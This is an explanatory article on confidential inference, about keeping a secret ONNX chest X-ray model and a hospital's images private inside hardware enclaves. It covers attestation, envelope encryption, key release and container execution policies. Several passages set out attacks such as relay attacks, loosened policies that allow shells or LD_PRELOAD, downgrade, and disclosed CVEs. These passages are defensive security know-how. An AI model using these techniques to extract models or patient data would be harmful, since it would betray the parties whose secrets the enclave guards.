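# Protecting the data and the model when a sandboxed ONNX model runs in a third party's enclave

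## The problem: a secret model, private data and a machine neither side fully trusts

Confidential inference means running a trained machine-learning model on another party's data while keeping the model secret from the data's owner and the data secret from the model's owner. Suppose a company has built a model that takes a chest X-ray and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of fourteen findings, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung. A hospital wants those scores for its own patients. The company (the model owner) will not hand over an unencrypted copy of the model, since anyone with a copy can keep using it without paying. The hospital (the data owner) will not send its images to the company, since it is accountable to its patients and under privacy law for where they end up. So the company ships the model as an encrypted file, and the two look for a machine that can run it on the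 hospital's images. Only the hospital may see the scores, and the company receives only a monthly count of images for billing.

In a similar medical example, which Microsoft lists among the uses of shared data environments, a proprietary model runs on patient records to find candidates for a clinical trial without revealing the model's weights. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (Chen, Dethise and colleagues, 2024) describes the same deadlock in training, where a biotech company's drug-design model needs data that only hospitals have.

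Some machine has to hold both secrets at once, because running the model means multiplying its actual weights by the actual pixel values. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, starts from this fact. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on data without decrypting them, would remove the need, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for the scale and speed that AI inference demands. That objection is weaker for an X-ray classifier, which is much smaller than a large language model, but the encryption would still require a lot of computation. In practice, then, the model runs on unencrypted data on a machine controlled by an operator. The operator is whoever controls the physical machine and its host software, whether a cloud company, the hospital itself or another party, and can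 ordinarily read everything in the machine's memory.

### What the hardware can prove

An enclave is a computing environment that the processor isolates and encrypts to protect it from the machine's operator. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes three steps: the processor reads data from the memory chips and decrypts them, the program computes on them in isolation, and the processor encrypts the results before returning them to memory. The host's operating system and its hypervisor (the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) can still start and stop the enclave, but they can read only ciphertext. Some enclaves hold a single process, as with Intel's SGX. Others, called confidential virtual machines, hold a whole virtual machine, as with AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. The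 trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold, including the processor, its firmware and whatever runs inside the enclave.

According to ANSSI, the processor needs the enclave's first code unencrypted to start it, so anyone who has the file can read a secret placed in that code. This is why the model is sent separately. Usually, a small public program starts first and then fetches the secret part in encrypted form.

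Attestation lets a remote party verify what an enclave is running. At launch, the hardware computes a cryptographic hash, called the measurement, of the software loaded into the enclave. On request, it produces a report of the measurement and the enclave's settings, signed with a key rooted in the chip. The recipient checks the signature against the manufacturer's public certificates and compares the measurement with the one it expects. The company can then give the model's decryption key only to an enclave that meets its conditions, a practice called key release. The hospital needs the same assurance before it sends an image, which is why Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* calls for mutual attestation. Encryption provides little assurance without this step, and the Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) does not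 classify a confidential virtual machine as confidential computing unless it is remotely attested.

This comes close to solving the company's problem, at least on paper, but not the hospital's. A measurement identifies software by its hash, which reassures only someone who knows that the software with that hash is harmless. The hospital cannot know this about the model, because the arrangement is meant to keep the hospital from seeing it. A hash of the encrypted file would show that today's model is the same as yesterday's, but not what the model does with an X-ray. Chen and colleagues write that once a secret model runs inside an enclave, no one can detect whether it is trying to leak private data. The encryption that keeps the operator from prying also keeps the data owner from monitoring the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic likewise observe that a data owner who cannot audit the workload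 has to trust the model owner outright.

### Confining what nobody may inspect

With an ordinary enclave, the user has to trust the application inside. *Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) removed that requirement by putting a sandbox inside the enclave. The sandbox is a set of software restrictions that keep untrusted code from reaching the network, storage or other processes. The paper's examples included a health-analysis service whose code the user cannot read. *Chiron* (2018) applied the idea to machine learning where the provider keeps its training code secret, and Chen and colleagues have since applied it to confidential virtual machines.

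The sandbox divides the software in the enclave into public code, which anyone may read, and the model, which only the company knows. The public code loads the model, runs it and controls what it can send out. The hospital can study the source of this code, and attestation then proves that the same code is running. The hospital cannot read the model, so it relies on the public code to contain it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a loader built this way, which can serve many models and holds none of the model owner's secrets. They add that if the company alone compiles the loader, the hospital cannot be sure that the program matches the published source. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the source and the parties compare the results.

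Most current designs package these pieces as containers. A container bundles a program with the files and libraries it needs, so standard tools can start it on many machines. A confidential container runs inside a confidential virtual machine under a policy that outsiders can check. *Parma* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues, 2023) explains why the policy is necessary. Software on the host sends commands to an agent inside the virtual machine to start containers, but the attestation report on its own covers only the virtual machine's initial state. A dishonest operator could start the correct containers, wait until a secret has arrived, and then load another container that opens a back door.

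Johnson and colleagues' answer is an execution policy, which lists the containers, commands, mounts (attached storage) and host requests that the agent will accept. The agent refuses everything else, and the policy's hash goes into a field of the attestation report that no one can alter after launch. A party that verifies the report therefore learns what the host can make the machine do later. The researchers add that the user must have examined the policy and found its use of the data acceptable. The policy restricts only what the host may request, so a permitted container can still misuse an image that it has legitimately received. The sandbox is meant to prevent that misuse.

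The model is stored in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a file format that describes a model as a graph of standard mathematical operators plus weights. Each node names an operation, such as a convolution or a matrix multiplication, and the connections show which results feed into which node. A separate program called a runtime reads the file and carries out the operations; ONNX Runtime is the best known. This arrangement appeals to the hospital because the runtime is public and can sit in the part of the system that everyone inspects. A secret file of arithmetic should also have fewer ways to cause harm than a secret program, although the format and its runtimes allow some exceptions.

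### The 2022 clean-room design

Lokam's 2022 slides from Microsoft Research India, *Confidential Clean Rooms for Compliant AI*, combine these parts in a design very close to the X-ray case. A clean room is a controlled environment in which organisations combine data or models without showing them to each other. Lokam's version is a group of containers inside a hardware-isolated virtual machine (AMD SEV-SNP is the example given) running a bare-bones Linux kernel. One container holds the "business logic", for example the ONNX code of a machine-learning model. Lokam treats this code as untrusted and confines it in a sandbox.

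Helper containers called sidecars, which the parties do trust, run alongside it. They attest the enclave and its configuration and perform policy checks. A proxy intercepts everything that enters or leaves. Lokam chose Envoy, an open-source network proxy, and paired it with Open Policy Agent, a rule engine whose rules are written in the Rego language.

In outline, the hospital's software would verify the attestation, then send an encrypted image and a policy on how the clean room may use it. The image would be decrypted only inside the virtual machine. The proxy would consult the rule engine, pass the image to the model and receive the scores. The rule engine could also check the scores before they leave, for example by requiring exactly fourteen numbers between 0 and 1. The model would have no other permitted way to send data out.

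Clean rooms can also form a chain. Two of them open an encrypted connection and exchange attestation evidence before passing any data. Lokam's example is a loan application, in which tax records, invoices, bank statements and credit-bureau data go through statement analysis, feature extraction and inference to produce a loan offer.

The slides promise "no exfiltration" from the sandboxed container, exfiltration being the removal of the data owner's data to someone not entitled to them. That is a strong promise for a design that rests on checking traffic, since a rule can confirm the format of an answer much more easily than its innocence. Lokam's own list of challenges takes up part of the problem:

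- **Checking privacy claims.** Someone has to validate the privacy guarantees of the business logic. One example is whether a training pipeline really delivers differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect the result. Another worry is that an outsider could infer people's attributes from a trained model.
- **Certification.** A trusted third party would verify the code offline, and the container's attestation would then carry the certificate.
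- **Auditing tools.** Auditors need ways to estimate how much a model reveals, including whether a particular person's record was in its training data.

Most of the list concerns training. Certification is the most useful item for the hospital, because it lets an examiner whom both sides accept inspect the model on the hospital's behalf. The company must then show its secret model to at least one outsider, and the examiner must be able to recognise a hidden leak among a great many weights, which is hard. The list does not mention signals sent through timing or shared hardware, or an operator who opens the server's case.

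One successor to the design is Azure Confidential Clean Rooms, which Microsoft built on its confidential containers and described as helping to secure both data and model from exfiltration. Microsoft told customers of the limited preview not to process personal or regulated data there, which would exclude the hospital. A product list shown by Microsoft's Russinovich (2026) still had clean rooms in preview, although confidential containers on Azure Container Instances were generally available. Lokam had presented the idea as the next step for an Indian data-sharing framework, the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture. iSPIRT, an Indian technology think tank, now describes a version of that framework for AI inference inside clean rooms.

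### Three places to put the enclave

The machine could be in a customer's own building or in a public cloud, and the definition in the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) covers both. The location matters because it determines who has physical access to the hardware.

**On the data owner's premises.** The hospital runs the server in its own computer room, so it is both data owner and operator. Its images never leave the building, and it can put the machine behind its own firewall, which the company had no part in designing. The company is worse off because hospital technicians and maintenance contractors have unlimited time alone with the hardware. ANSSI notes that chip makers explicitly exclude physical attacks from what their enclaves are meant to withstand.

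In this arrangement, the hospital rents a confidential virtual machine in its own cloud account. Its administrators can start, stop and reconfigure the machine but have no physical access to it. The cloud company's engineers control the hypervisor, and its data-centre staff have physical access. In *IOValve*, Lee, Drean and colleagues (2025) argue that the cloud provider should be treated as several actors. They do not count a large, reputable company as an attacker, because it would risk ruin by stealing from its customers. They do count its thousands of employees as a danger, but mostly through software, because few work on site, and those who do are watched by cameras and guards and can reach only one facility. Outside hackers have no physical access. Lee and colleagues therefore defend against software attacks and trust the hardware and the data centre's physical security.

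ANSSI is less comfortable and considers the technology too weak against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. It advises anyone worried about such attacks to find a provider they trust or use dedicated hardware in a controlled place. It also points out that cloud companies often supply some of the code inside a confidential virtual machine, such as its firmware, which customers frequently cannot review. Both positions leave the hospital and the company relying on the firm that owns the building. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* acknowledges that the system Anthropic is developing also relies, for now, on its compute providers for physical security and the hypervisor. The reasoning of Lee and colleagues does not apply to the hospital's computer room, though, because an attacker needs access to only that one building and no guard there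 protects the company's interests against the hospital's own staff.

**At a neutral operator.** A research institute or a specialist firm could run the machine for both sides. *TRUCE* (2024) considers this arrangement for testing language models on secret benchmarks, where the model's publisher and the benchmark's owner have much the same conflict as the company and the hospital. In the simplest version, both sides trust a third party to run the test without encryption. With an enclave, each side encrypts its model or benchmark under the enclave's public key, and the model's structure and weights stay hidden from the benchmark's owner. The operator's technicians have physical access to the hardware, or a cloud company's do if the operator rents its machines, but the hospital and the company have none. The drawbacks are that the images leave the hospital, although encrypted, and that each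 side depends on the operator having no reason to favour the other.

### Who might attack, and from where

In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's threat model, each party treats the other two as threat actors. Applying this model to the X-ray case and adding pairs of parties gives the following adversaries.

| Adversary | What it wants | What it can touch |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious model owner | Patients' images, or facts about patients | The design of the model, and so everything the model computes; any messages that reach its own servers, such as key requests and billing counts |
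| Curious data owner | A copy of the model, or a good imitation | The images it submits and the scores it gets back; on its own premises, the machine as well |
| Operator | The images, the model or both | Host software, storage, network traffic, encrypted memory and the timing of events; the hardware, through staff on site |
| Model owner with operator | Patients' images | The model's behaviour from inside the enclave, and everything visible from outside it |
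| Data owner with operator | The model | Inputs of its own choosing and their scores, together with the host and the hardware |
| Model owner with data owner | Other data owners' records, where several share a system | The model, plus one data owner's inputs and results |

The last row does not apply when there is only one hospital. Chen and colleagues include it because several data owners contribute to the same training run in their setting, and one of them might help the model owner learn the others' data. On the hospital's own premises, the data owner and the operator are the same organisation, so the company faces their combined powers even without collusion.

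The operator has wide powers even when the enclave works as intended. Johnson and colleagues assume that it can alter container definitions, change or delete any network message, ask the virtual machine to run arbitrary commands and request debugging information. It may also learn secrets from a side channel, an unintended physical or timing trace. It can also switch the machine off, which enclaves do not prevent and the designs described here do not try to prevent.

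The curious hospital may be able to copy the model without breaking any of its protections. In *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing*, Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi (2022) describe model extraction, in which attackers send a model many queries and train a substitute on the answers. The attack works through the service that the hospital is paying for.

A malicious company acting alone can hide patient data in the model's output, but the scores go to the hospital, so the company must still find a way to get hold of them. If it has an accomplice at the operator, the model needs only a covert channel, a signal sent on purpose through something not meant to carry messages, such as running time. Hunt and colleagues planned for this alliance from the start, since the firm that writes a service may also own the computers it runs on. They worried especially about system calls, the requests that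 a program makes to the operating system, because in a process-sized enclave the operator's own system receives them. A confidential virtual machine handles those calls with its own operating system inside the enclave, so the operator sees less, though disk accesses, network packets and the time each image takes remain visible from outside.

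## How the model and the data are unlocked inside the container

The company can leave its encrypted model on any disk, including the operator's, because the file is useless without its key. The hospital can do the same with a folder of encrypted X-rays. Protecting the model and the X-rays therefore depends on who receives the keys, and on what evidence. Azure Samples' *Azure Clean Room Samples*, a public repository of Microsoft demonstration code, includes a similar case, in which a protected model runs on another party's sensitive data. The firms are fictional. Fabrikam owns the model, as the company does, and Contosso owns the data, as the hospital does. Litware writes the application that handles both, and an operator hosts the clean room.

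### A key for the files and a key for the key

Each owner starts by generating a data encryption key, a random secret that both encrypts and decrypts. The sample creates one for each folder and uploads the encrypted files to cloud storage. The owner now has to get this key into the enclave. Delivering it by hand at every restart would be tedious, and leaving it in ordinary storage would give it to the operator. So the owner creates another key, the key encryption key, and uses it to encrypt, or "wrap", the data key. This is called envelope encryption. In symbols, with D for the data key and K for the key encryption key:

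- encrypted model = Encrypt(D, model)
- wrapped key = Wrap(K's public half, D)

Anyone may hold these two results, because decrypting the model requires D, and recovering D requires the private half of K. The owner keeps that private half in a hardware-backed key vault, under a policy that specifies what an enclave must prove before the vault releases K. The sample creates a new K for each contract, so the company could admit another hospital by rewrapping D, a short key, without encrypting the whole model again.

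The sample uses server-side encryption, in which the storage service encrypts the file with a key that the customer supplies. The service therefore briefly handles both the key and the unencrypted file, so a real company should avoid this shortcut. Azure Samples recommends encrypting on the owner's own machine, which is the only real option for an owner that treats the cloud operator as an adversary.

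### Voting on what will run

Next, the parties agree on the software. They join a consortium, each identifying itself with a certificate. The consortium's governance service runs on Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework. Each party then writes its part of a contract. Fabrikam and Contosso list their encrypted files, while Litware specifies the container image, its command, its environment variables and the folders it may read. The operator merges the parts, and every party votes on the merged contract.

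The parties also vote on the deployment. The operator generates and proposes a template for starting the containers and a matching execution policy. This vote matters more than the contract vote because the release policies will refer to the execution policy's hash. In the sample's instructions, the parties accept both proposals "without any verification". That is harmless in a demonstration, but a hospital that copied the script would approve a policy it had not read.

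The parties vote separately on logs, since a log line can contain patient data. In the sample, the logs go to Litware's storage. Azure Samples suggests that a party worried about leaks send them to its own storage first, under its own key, and pass them on only after reading them. The hospital would do well to insist on this. It should also watch for documents attached to the contract, which the application reads at runtime. The parties can vote on these documents after deployment, so a later vote can change what the application does without changing the enclave's measurement.

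### From a signed report to a released key

Once the votes are in, the operator starts the containers. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release with Confidential containers on Azure Container Instance (ACI)* and Johnson and colleagues describe the exchange that follows. For the company's model on an AMD processor, it goes like this:

1. The company has already attached a release policy to its key encryption key. The policy names an attestation service and the values the company expects, including the hash of the approved execution policy.
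2. A helper container in the enclave generates a fresh RSA key pair (RSA is a widely used public-key method) and keeps the private half in the enclave's memory.
3. The helper asks the processor's security firmware for an attestation report. The report contains the launch measurement, the execution policy's hash and, in a field that the requester fills, a hash of the new RSA public key.
4. The helper collects the chip's certificates, which on Azure come from the host. A dishonest host gains nothing by altering them, because the chain has to end at AMD's own root certificate.
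5. The attestation service checks the signature and the certificates, then returns a signed token that lists the report's contents as claims.
6. The helper sends this token to the company's key vault, with another token for the identity that Azure gave the container group.
7. If the claims satisfy the release policy, the vault encrypts the key under the RSA public key and returns it. The helper decrypts it, unwraps the data key and opens the model file.

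The hospital's vault goes through the same steps with its own release policy. In the sample, the decrypted files then appear to the application as ordinary folders. Johnson and colleagues tested a similar arrangement with NVIDIA's Triton inference server. A helper fetched the key and opened the encrypted model, and Triton needed no changes.

The RSA key in step 2 stops an attacker from using a copied report to read the vault's reply. A report is not secret, so an attacker could copy one and show it to the vault. But the vault would encrypt its reply with the public key named in that report, and only the enclave has the private key.

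On Azure, Microsoft runs the host, the attestation service and the vault. These may be well separated inside the company, but an owner who distrusts Microsoft as a whole gains little from Microsoft's own attestation result. The owner can instead run Trustee, a key and attestation server from the open-source project Confidential Containers, on its own machine. According to Confidential Containers' *Policies*, Trustee uses an attestation policy to evaluate the hardware evidence and a resource policy to determine which workload gets which secret. CITADEL++, Chen and colleagues' training system, runs its key service in a separate enclave.

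### What the launch measurement leaves out

When a confidential virtual machine starts, the hypervisor copies its first pages into memory and the processor adds each page to a running hash. The processor fixes the hash when the launch is complete, so the hash doesn't cover anything the machine later reads from disk or over the network. That includes the container images and, in some set-ups, parts of the operating system. Engineers therefore design the software that the hash covers to check whatever it loads next.

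Measured boot does this for the start-up sequence. Each stage hashes the next one before running it and folds the result into a register:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(next stage))

Here H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Software that starts later can add to the register but cannot restore an earlier value, so it cannot hide an earlier stage. Intel TDX signs the registers as part of its report. The verifier also receives a log of the boot events, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the signed values.

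Hashing a whole disk image before every use would be slow, so the Linux feature dm-verity uses a hash tree instead. It splits the image into blocks, normally of 4,096 bytes, and hashes each one. It then packs the hashes into blocks, hashes those, and repeats until a single root hash remains. A block holds 128 hashes of 32 bytes, so a one-gibibyte image, with 262,144 data blocks, needs three levels of hash blocks, containing 2,048, 16 and 1 blocks. Reading a data block from this image takes at most four hash checks up to the root, and a change to any byte of that block makes a check fail.

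The root hash must come from somewhere the host cannot alter. In Contrast, a confidential-container product from Edgeless Systems, the root hash of the operating system's disk is part of the launch measurement, and the hashes for the container images are in the execution policy. A container image is a stack of layers. Johnson and colleagues' agent checks the order of the layers as well as each layer's hash, because a host could otherwise combine genuine layers into a container that nobody approved. The hash tree detects changes but does not keep the layers secret. The host downloads them unencrypted, so the company must keep its model out of them and supply it as a separate encrypted file.

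The report also contains the execution policy's hash, in a field that the host fills in at launch. AMD calls this field HOSTDATA and Intel calls it MRCONFIGID. If a dishonest host supplied a lenient policy along with that policy's hash, the report would show the wrong hash and the vaults would not release their keys. If the host put the approved hash in the report but supplied a different policy, the software inside the enclave would detect the mismatch, because it hashes the policy again before using it.

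In Confidential Containers, the hash covers a file called Init-Data. According to the project's documentation, this file holds the execution policy and the settings for attestation and the secrets service, such as the key server's address. If a host changed that address to send the enclave to a false key server, the hash would also change.

### Reading an execution policy

Johnson and colleagues' policy controls seventeen kinds of host request, from mounting a disk to reading a log. The simplified extract below shows part of a policy the X-ray service might use. Its main field names come from Microsoft's policy code, as documented on pkg.go.dev, an index of software packages in the Go language.

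```
containers := [{
  "command": ["/usr/bin/serve", "/mnt/model/xray.onnx"],
  "env_rules": [{"pattern": "MODE=inference", "strategy": "string"}],
  "layers": ["root-hash-of-layer-1", "root-hash-of-layer-2"],
  "mounts": [{"destination": "/mnt/model", "options": ["ro"]}],
  "exec_processes": [],
  "allow_elevated": false,
  "allow_stdio_access": false
}]
allow_dump_stacks := false
allow_runtime_logging := false
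```

The host may start only one program, from two known layers, with one fixed environment variable and read-only access to the model. Small edits would remove much of this protection.

If someone adds `/bin/sh` to the empty `exec_processes` list so that engineers can fix problems, the host can open a shell in the container after the keys have arrived, read the decrypted model and print it. Attestation would still succeed, because the parties approved a policy that allows the shell. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure*, a set-up guide for confidential containers, warns against using the permissive default policy in production. It tells users to at least disable the request that starts a command in a running container, since a cluster administrator could use it to reach sensitive data. A Red Hat development ticket proposes a restrictive default.

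If the rule for environment variables were a pattern that matches any text, the host could set any variable it liked. Many programs read the address of a log server or network proxy from a variable, so the host could redirect their traffic to itself. On Linux, the variable `LD_PRELOAD` makes a program load an extra library before its others. If the host could also get a library file into the container, it could use this variable to run its own code beside the model.

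Enabling logging is the easiest mistake to make, because engineers want logs. When `allow_stdio_access` is on, everything the program prints goes to the host, including any error message that quotes part of an image. A stack dump shows the host what the enclave's programs were doing when the dump was taken.

Johnson and colleagues argue that a good policy protects the container for as long as it runs, and they describe the argument as an inductive proof. The enclave starts in a state that the hardware has measured, and every later change that the host can cause has to pass a check in the policy. If each check refuses anything that would break confidentiality or integrity, no sequence of requests can break them either. The logic is sound, but it depends on every request reaching a check and on each check being strict enough. The researchers support both assumptions with careful design rather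 than a machine-checked proof. The policy adds about 1% to the running time of their inference test.

### A design in which both owners check the enclave themselves

Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, do not use a shared attestation service. In their setting, a model owner has a LoRA adapter, a small set of secret weights that specialises a public language model for one task. The adapter changes a layer's public weights W to W + (α/r)BA, where A and B are narrow secret matrices, r is their shared inner dimension and α sets the strength of the change. A client has confidential prompts, and neither the client nor the model owner trusts the cloud operator who runs the machine.

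The client and the adapter owner each open a separate connection to the enclave using TLS, the standard protocol for encrypted web traffic, and send a fresh 32-byte random challenge. The enclave hashes each challenge together with its TLS public key, the session's identifier, the party's role, the name of the workload and a hash of the boot log, and the processor puts the result in its signed report. Each party then checks the signature, the state of the platform, the software, and whether the report matches its connection. The owner sends its decryption key only if all four checks pass. The enclave decrypts and loads the adapter, and the client sends the prompts after its own checks pass.

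A program that verifies a file on disk and then reopens it may get a different file the second time. Li and colleagues' loader also avoids this problem by reading the base model, the tokenizer (which splits text into units) and the adapter into memory, verifying those bytes and passing the same bytes to the inference engine.

The researchers tested the service on Google Cloud with models of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Both parties' checks succeeded in all 144 sessions across twelve restarts. The most persuasive result came by accident, when an automatic update changed three entries in the boot menu. The verifier rejected the boot log before the owner released its key, even though Intel still rated the platform as up to date. The loader also rejected all four altered packages they tried with each model. On 400 dialogue tasks, 100 summaries and 32 sets of meeting minutes, the protected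 service gave exactly the same output as an unprotected program in the same virtual machine.

| Measurement on the 32 GB machine | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time per request, protected service | 1.824 s | 6.837 s | 11.066 s |
| Mean time per request, plain program in the same enclave | 1.593 s | 6.567 s | 10.803 s |
| Added time | 0.231 s | 0.270 s | 0.263 s |
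| From receiving the key to being ready | 9.40 s | 19.19 s | 28.98 s |

The added time is nearly constant, so it matters less for larger models. These figures exclude the time the enclave itself adds, because the plain program also ran inside one. The researchers also timed the largest model on a confidential graphics processor, which was 36.6 times as fast as the enclave's ordinary processor in a matched test. The graphics processor run did not include the two-party key release.

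Under this design, the hospital knows who checks the enclave but not what the secret model does inside it. In the work by Li and colleagues, the client approves the base model in advance and knows where the adapter's matrices fit into it. By contrast, the company's entire ONNX file is secret, including its structure.

### Loose, outdated and relayed evidence

A valid report proves only that an enclave matches the values an owner decided to check. If the company's release policy required a genuine AMD chip but left out the execution policy's hash, any container on such a chip could get the model's key. Leaving out the hash saves owners work. Johnson and colleagues point out that every change to a container image, even an urgent security fix, changes the execution policy and forces an update to each release policy that refers to it. Li and colleagues' verifier stopped the service over a routine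 update for the same reason. The Azure sample also assembles its execution policy from precalculated pieces by default, for convenience. Computing the policy afresh takes ten to fifteen minutes, which is a short wait for a hospital that wants to check the operator's work.

Old software can also pass the check. Suppose version 1 of the public code has a flaw and version 2 fixes it. If the company adds version 2 to its release policy but forgets to remove version 1, the operator can start version 1 and get a genuine, new report for it. A random challenge does not prevent this, because it only stops someone from reusing an old report. The owner has to withdraw its approval of the old version. The same applies to the processor's firmware. AMD's chips derive their signing key partly from the firmware version, and Li and colleagues' verifiers refuse any platform that Intel does not list as up to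 date.

An operator can also replace stored data with an older version. Johnson and colleagues protect writable disks with dm-integrity, a Linux feature that detects altered blocks but accepts earlier versions of the same blocks. If the X-ray service kept its monthly billing count on such a disk, the operator could restore an earlier copy, and the company would lose revenue. Hash trees that change with every write would prevent this but make the disk much slower.

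A relay attack uses a genuine, current report from the right enclave. The hospital connects to what it believes is the enclave but reaches an attacker's computer. The attacker connects to the real enclave, obtains a report and passes it to the hospital. If the report contains only the hospital's challenge, every check succeeds. The hospital then sends its images to the attacker, who reads them and forwards them to the real service so that the scores still come back. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, call this an endpoint-substitution relay.

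Stronger designs also put the server's certificate or public key in the report. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a relay then needs a private key that has leaked from the protected system. Researchers found that some products rely on that key staying secret. MITRE's *CVE-2026-33697*, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, describes a relay against Cocos AI, a confidential-computing platform. The attacker must first extract the enclave's temporary TLS key, for example through physical access or a side channel, and no patch was available when the entry appeared. According to Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs*, the researchers Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet showed in January 2026 that the weakness affects every current design that attests during the opening exchange of a TLS connection, including Meta's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast.

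This is a smaller concern for an owner who trusts the hardware, because an attacker who can take a TLS key from an enclave can probably take other secrets too. It matters more when the operator has time alone with the machine, although a physical attack that stole the processor's attestation key would let the attacker forge reports outright.

Fixes are still being developed. IETF's *Intra-handshake Attestation* (2026), a draft from the internet's main standards body, says that one proposed fix fails because it doesn't tie the attestation report to a secret shared by the two ends. The draft says that attesting after the opening exchange may work better. Gu and colleagues' system, TLSLatch, attests that the server's one-time key share for the connection came from inside the protected machine, and holds back outgoing traffic until that check succeeds. It works without changes to applications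 or certificates. Li and colleagues' attestation report includes the server's public key but no secret from the connection, so a stolen TLS key would probably defeat it as well.

### Flaws in the software that enforces the rules

Confidential Containers is meant to protect containers from the host, but it builds on Kata Containers, which runs containers in small virtual machines to protect the host from them. Valdez, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) warned that this mismatch could expose a range of vulnerabilities, and later flaws were consistent with that warning.

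*CVE-2026-64676*, from Croatia's national cybersecurity team, CERT.hr, describes two memory-management requests that Kata's agent accepted from the host without checking them against its policy. The feature was off by default, and version 4.0.0 fixed the flaw.

In other cases the check existed but was too weak. NVD's *CVE-2026-41326* (2026) describes a fault in Kata versions 3.4.0 to 3.28.0, whose rule for copying files into the virtual machine let the host write anywhere in the container's image. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-41326* explains that the host could then replace a program there and use it to send data out, even from a confidential virtual machine. A hash tree over the original layers does not prevent this, because the host adds new files through the agent. An August 2026 notice on Openwall's security mailing list (Openwall, 2026) reported another fault. The tool that generates policies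 for Confidential Containers wrote mount rules so loose that a host could supply its own content, and owners who approved the generated policy would have allowed this.

Microsoft's confidential containers on Azure had faults too. GCVE's *CVE-2026-21522* (2026) records a command-injection flaw, which could let data run as a command, in versions before 1.2.8. MITRE's *Microsoft ACI Confidential Containers Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) attributes the flaw to a text-matching pattern that accepted too much. The attacker needed high privileges, which ordinarily makes a flaw less serious. Here the operator is a potential attacker and already has high privileges on the host, so the "medium" rating may understate the danger. The US cybersecurity agency recorded no exploitation. GCVE's *CVE-2026-26122* (2026) records another flaw, an insecure default setting that could disclose information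 over a network.

A flaw disclosed in October 2025 affected Trustee, one of the systems around the container. It let any client change Trustee's attestation policy without proving that it was an administrator, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-61779* (2025). Anyone who could reach the server could therefore have weakened the evidence required for a key release. Version 0.15.0 fixed the flaw.

Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025) reported a flaw in how eight confidential-computing systems used a standard Linux tool for encrypting disks. Each disk begins with a header that names the encryption method, and the host could alter this header. The host could name a "null cipher", which leaves data unchanged, and so make the enclave write its secrets to disk in readable form. The launch measurement would not detect the change, because the header is on the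 disk and not in the measured memory. The affected projects had fixed the flaw before Trail of Bits published it.

Most of these flaws have patches, but each owner must also withdraw its approval of the unpatched version.

### What the December 2026 cryptography warning establishes

These steps depend on public-key cryptography. AMD and Intel sign their reports with elliptic-curve methods, and the vault in the example wraps the released key with RSA. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their "Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography" named no algorithms and withheld the methods. The companies say that they see no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum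 computers.

The statement establishes that some cryptography now in use is weaker than people believed, but it leaves open whether anyone can forge an attestation report. Bloomingbit (December 2026), in "FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...", relayed a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a common key size. That is mildly reassuring about key wrapping, but it has no bearing on elliptic-curve signatures.

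A break in the signatures would be worse for a running service than a break in the key wrapping. An attacker could start any software, sign a report containing the approved measurement and collect both owners' keys, but only until the owners stopped accepting such reports. If the wrapping were broken, anyone who had recorded an earlier key release could open it and obtain a key to the model. The owners can change how their vaults wrap keys, but they depend on AMD and Intel to change how the processors sign.

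## What an ONNX model can and cannot do

An ONNX file holds arithmetic and no machine code or script, so even without reading the company's secret file, the hospital can know a good deal about what it can do. This holds only while the runtime works correctly and nobody has extended it.

### Inside the file

Oliveira and Fiser's *Silent Sabotage* divides an ONNX model into four parts. The metadata give its name, version and description. The graph lists the nodes and their connections, the initializers hold the trained weights, and the last part specifies the inputs and outputs. Inputs, outputs and weights are all tensors, which are arrays of numbers with one or more dimensions. The X-ray model might take a 1 × 1 × 224 × 224 tensor (one image, one brightness channel, 224 rows and 224 columns) and return a 1 × 14 tensor.

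Each node has an operator, settings, and a domain, which identifies the collection that the operator comes from. The core standard operators belong to the domain `ai.onnx`, and companies add their own under other domain names. A node's settings can contain a smaller graph, and a model can define functions made of other operators, so anyone searching for a forbidden operator has to look inside these graphs and functions too.

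ONNX uses Protocol Buffers, a general format for structured data that limits a single message to two gigabytes. Larger models keep their weights in separate files, and the main file records a path, a starting position and a length for each tensor stored in those files. Many of ONNX's security flaws have come from these external data files.

Oliveira and Fiser mainly object that the ONNX format has no built-in signature, so anyone who can replace a file can change the model unnoticed. They found 1,453 different models in container registries that their owners had left open on the internet, and almost half were ONNX. Checking the file's hash would expose such a swap.

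### Pickle, TensorFlow and compiled models

Many PyTorch models come as pickle files. Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects, and a pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding them. An instruction can call a function that the file names, including one that runs a shell command. The call happens during loading, before the model receives an image. This problem persists in current software. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2024) page links to a February 2026 report that Flair, a Python language library, could run an attacker's code when it loaded a model through PyTorch.

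Steiakakis and Vasiliadis (2026), in *Trusted Yet Flexible*, reject pickle for enclaves because it defeats attestation. Attestation measures the program that starts, but a pickle file could then load another program that nobody measured.

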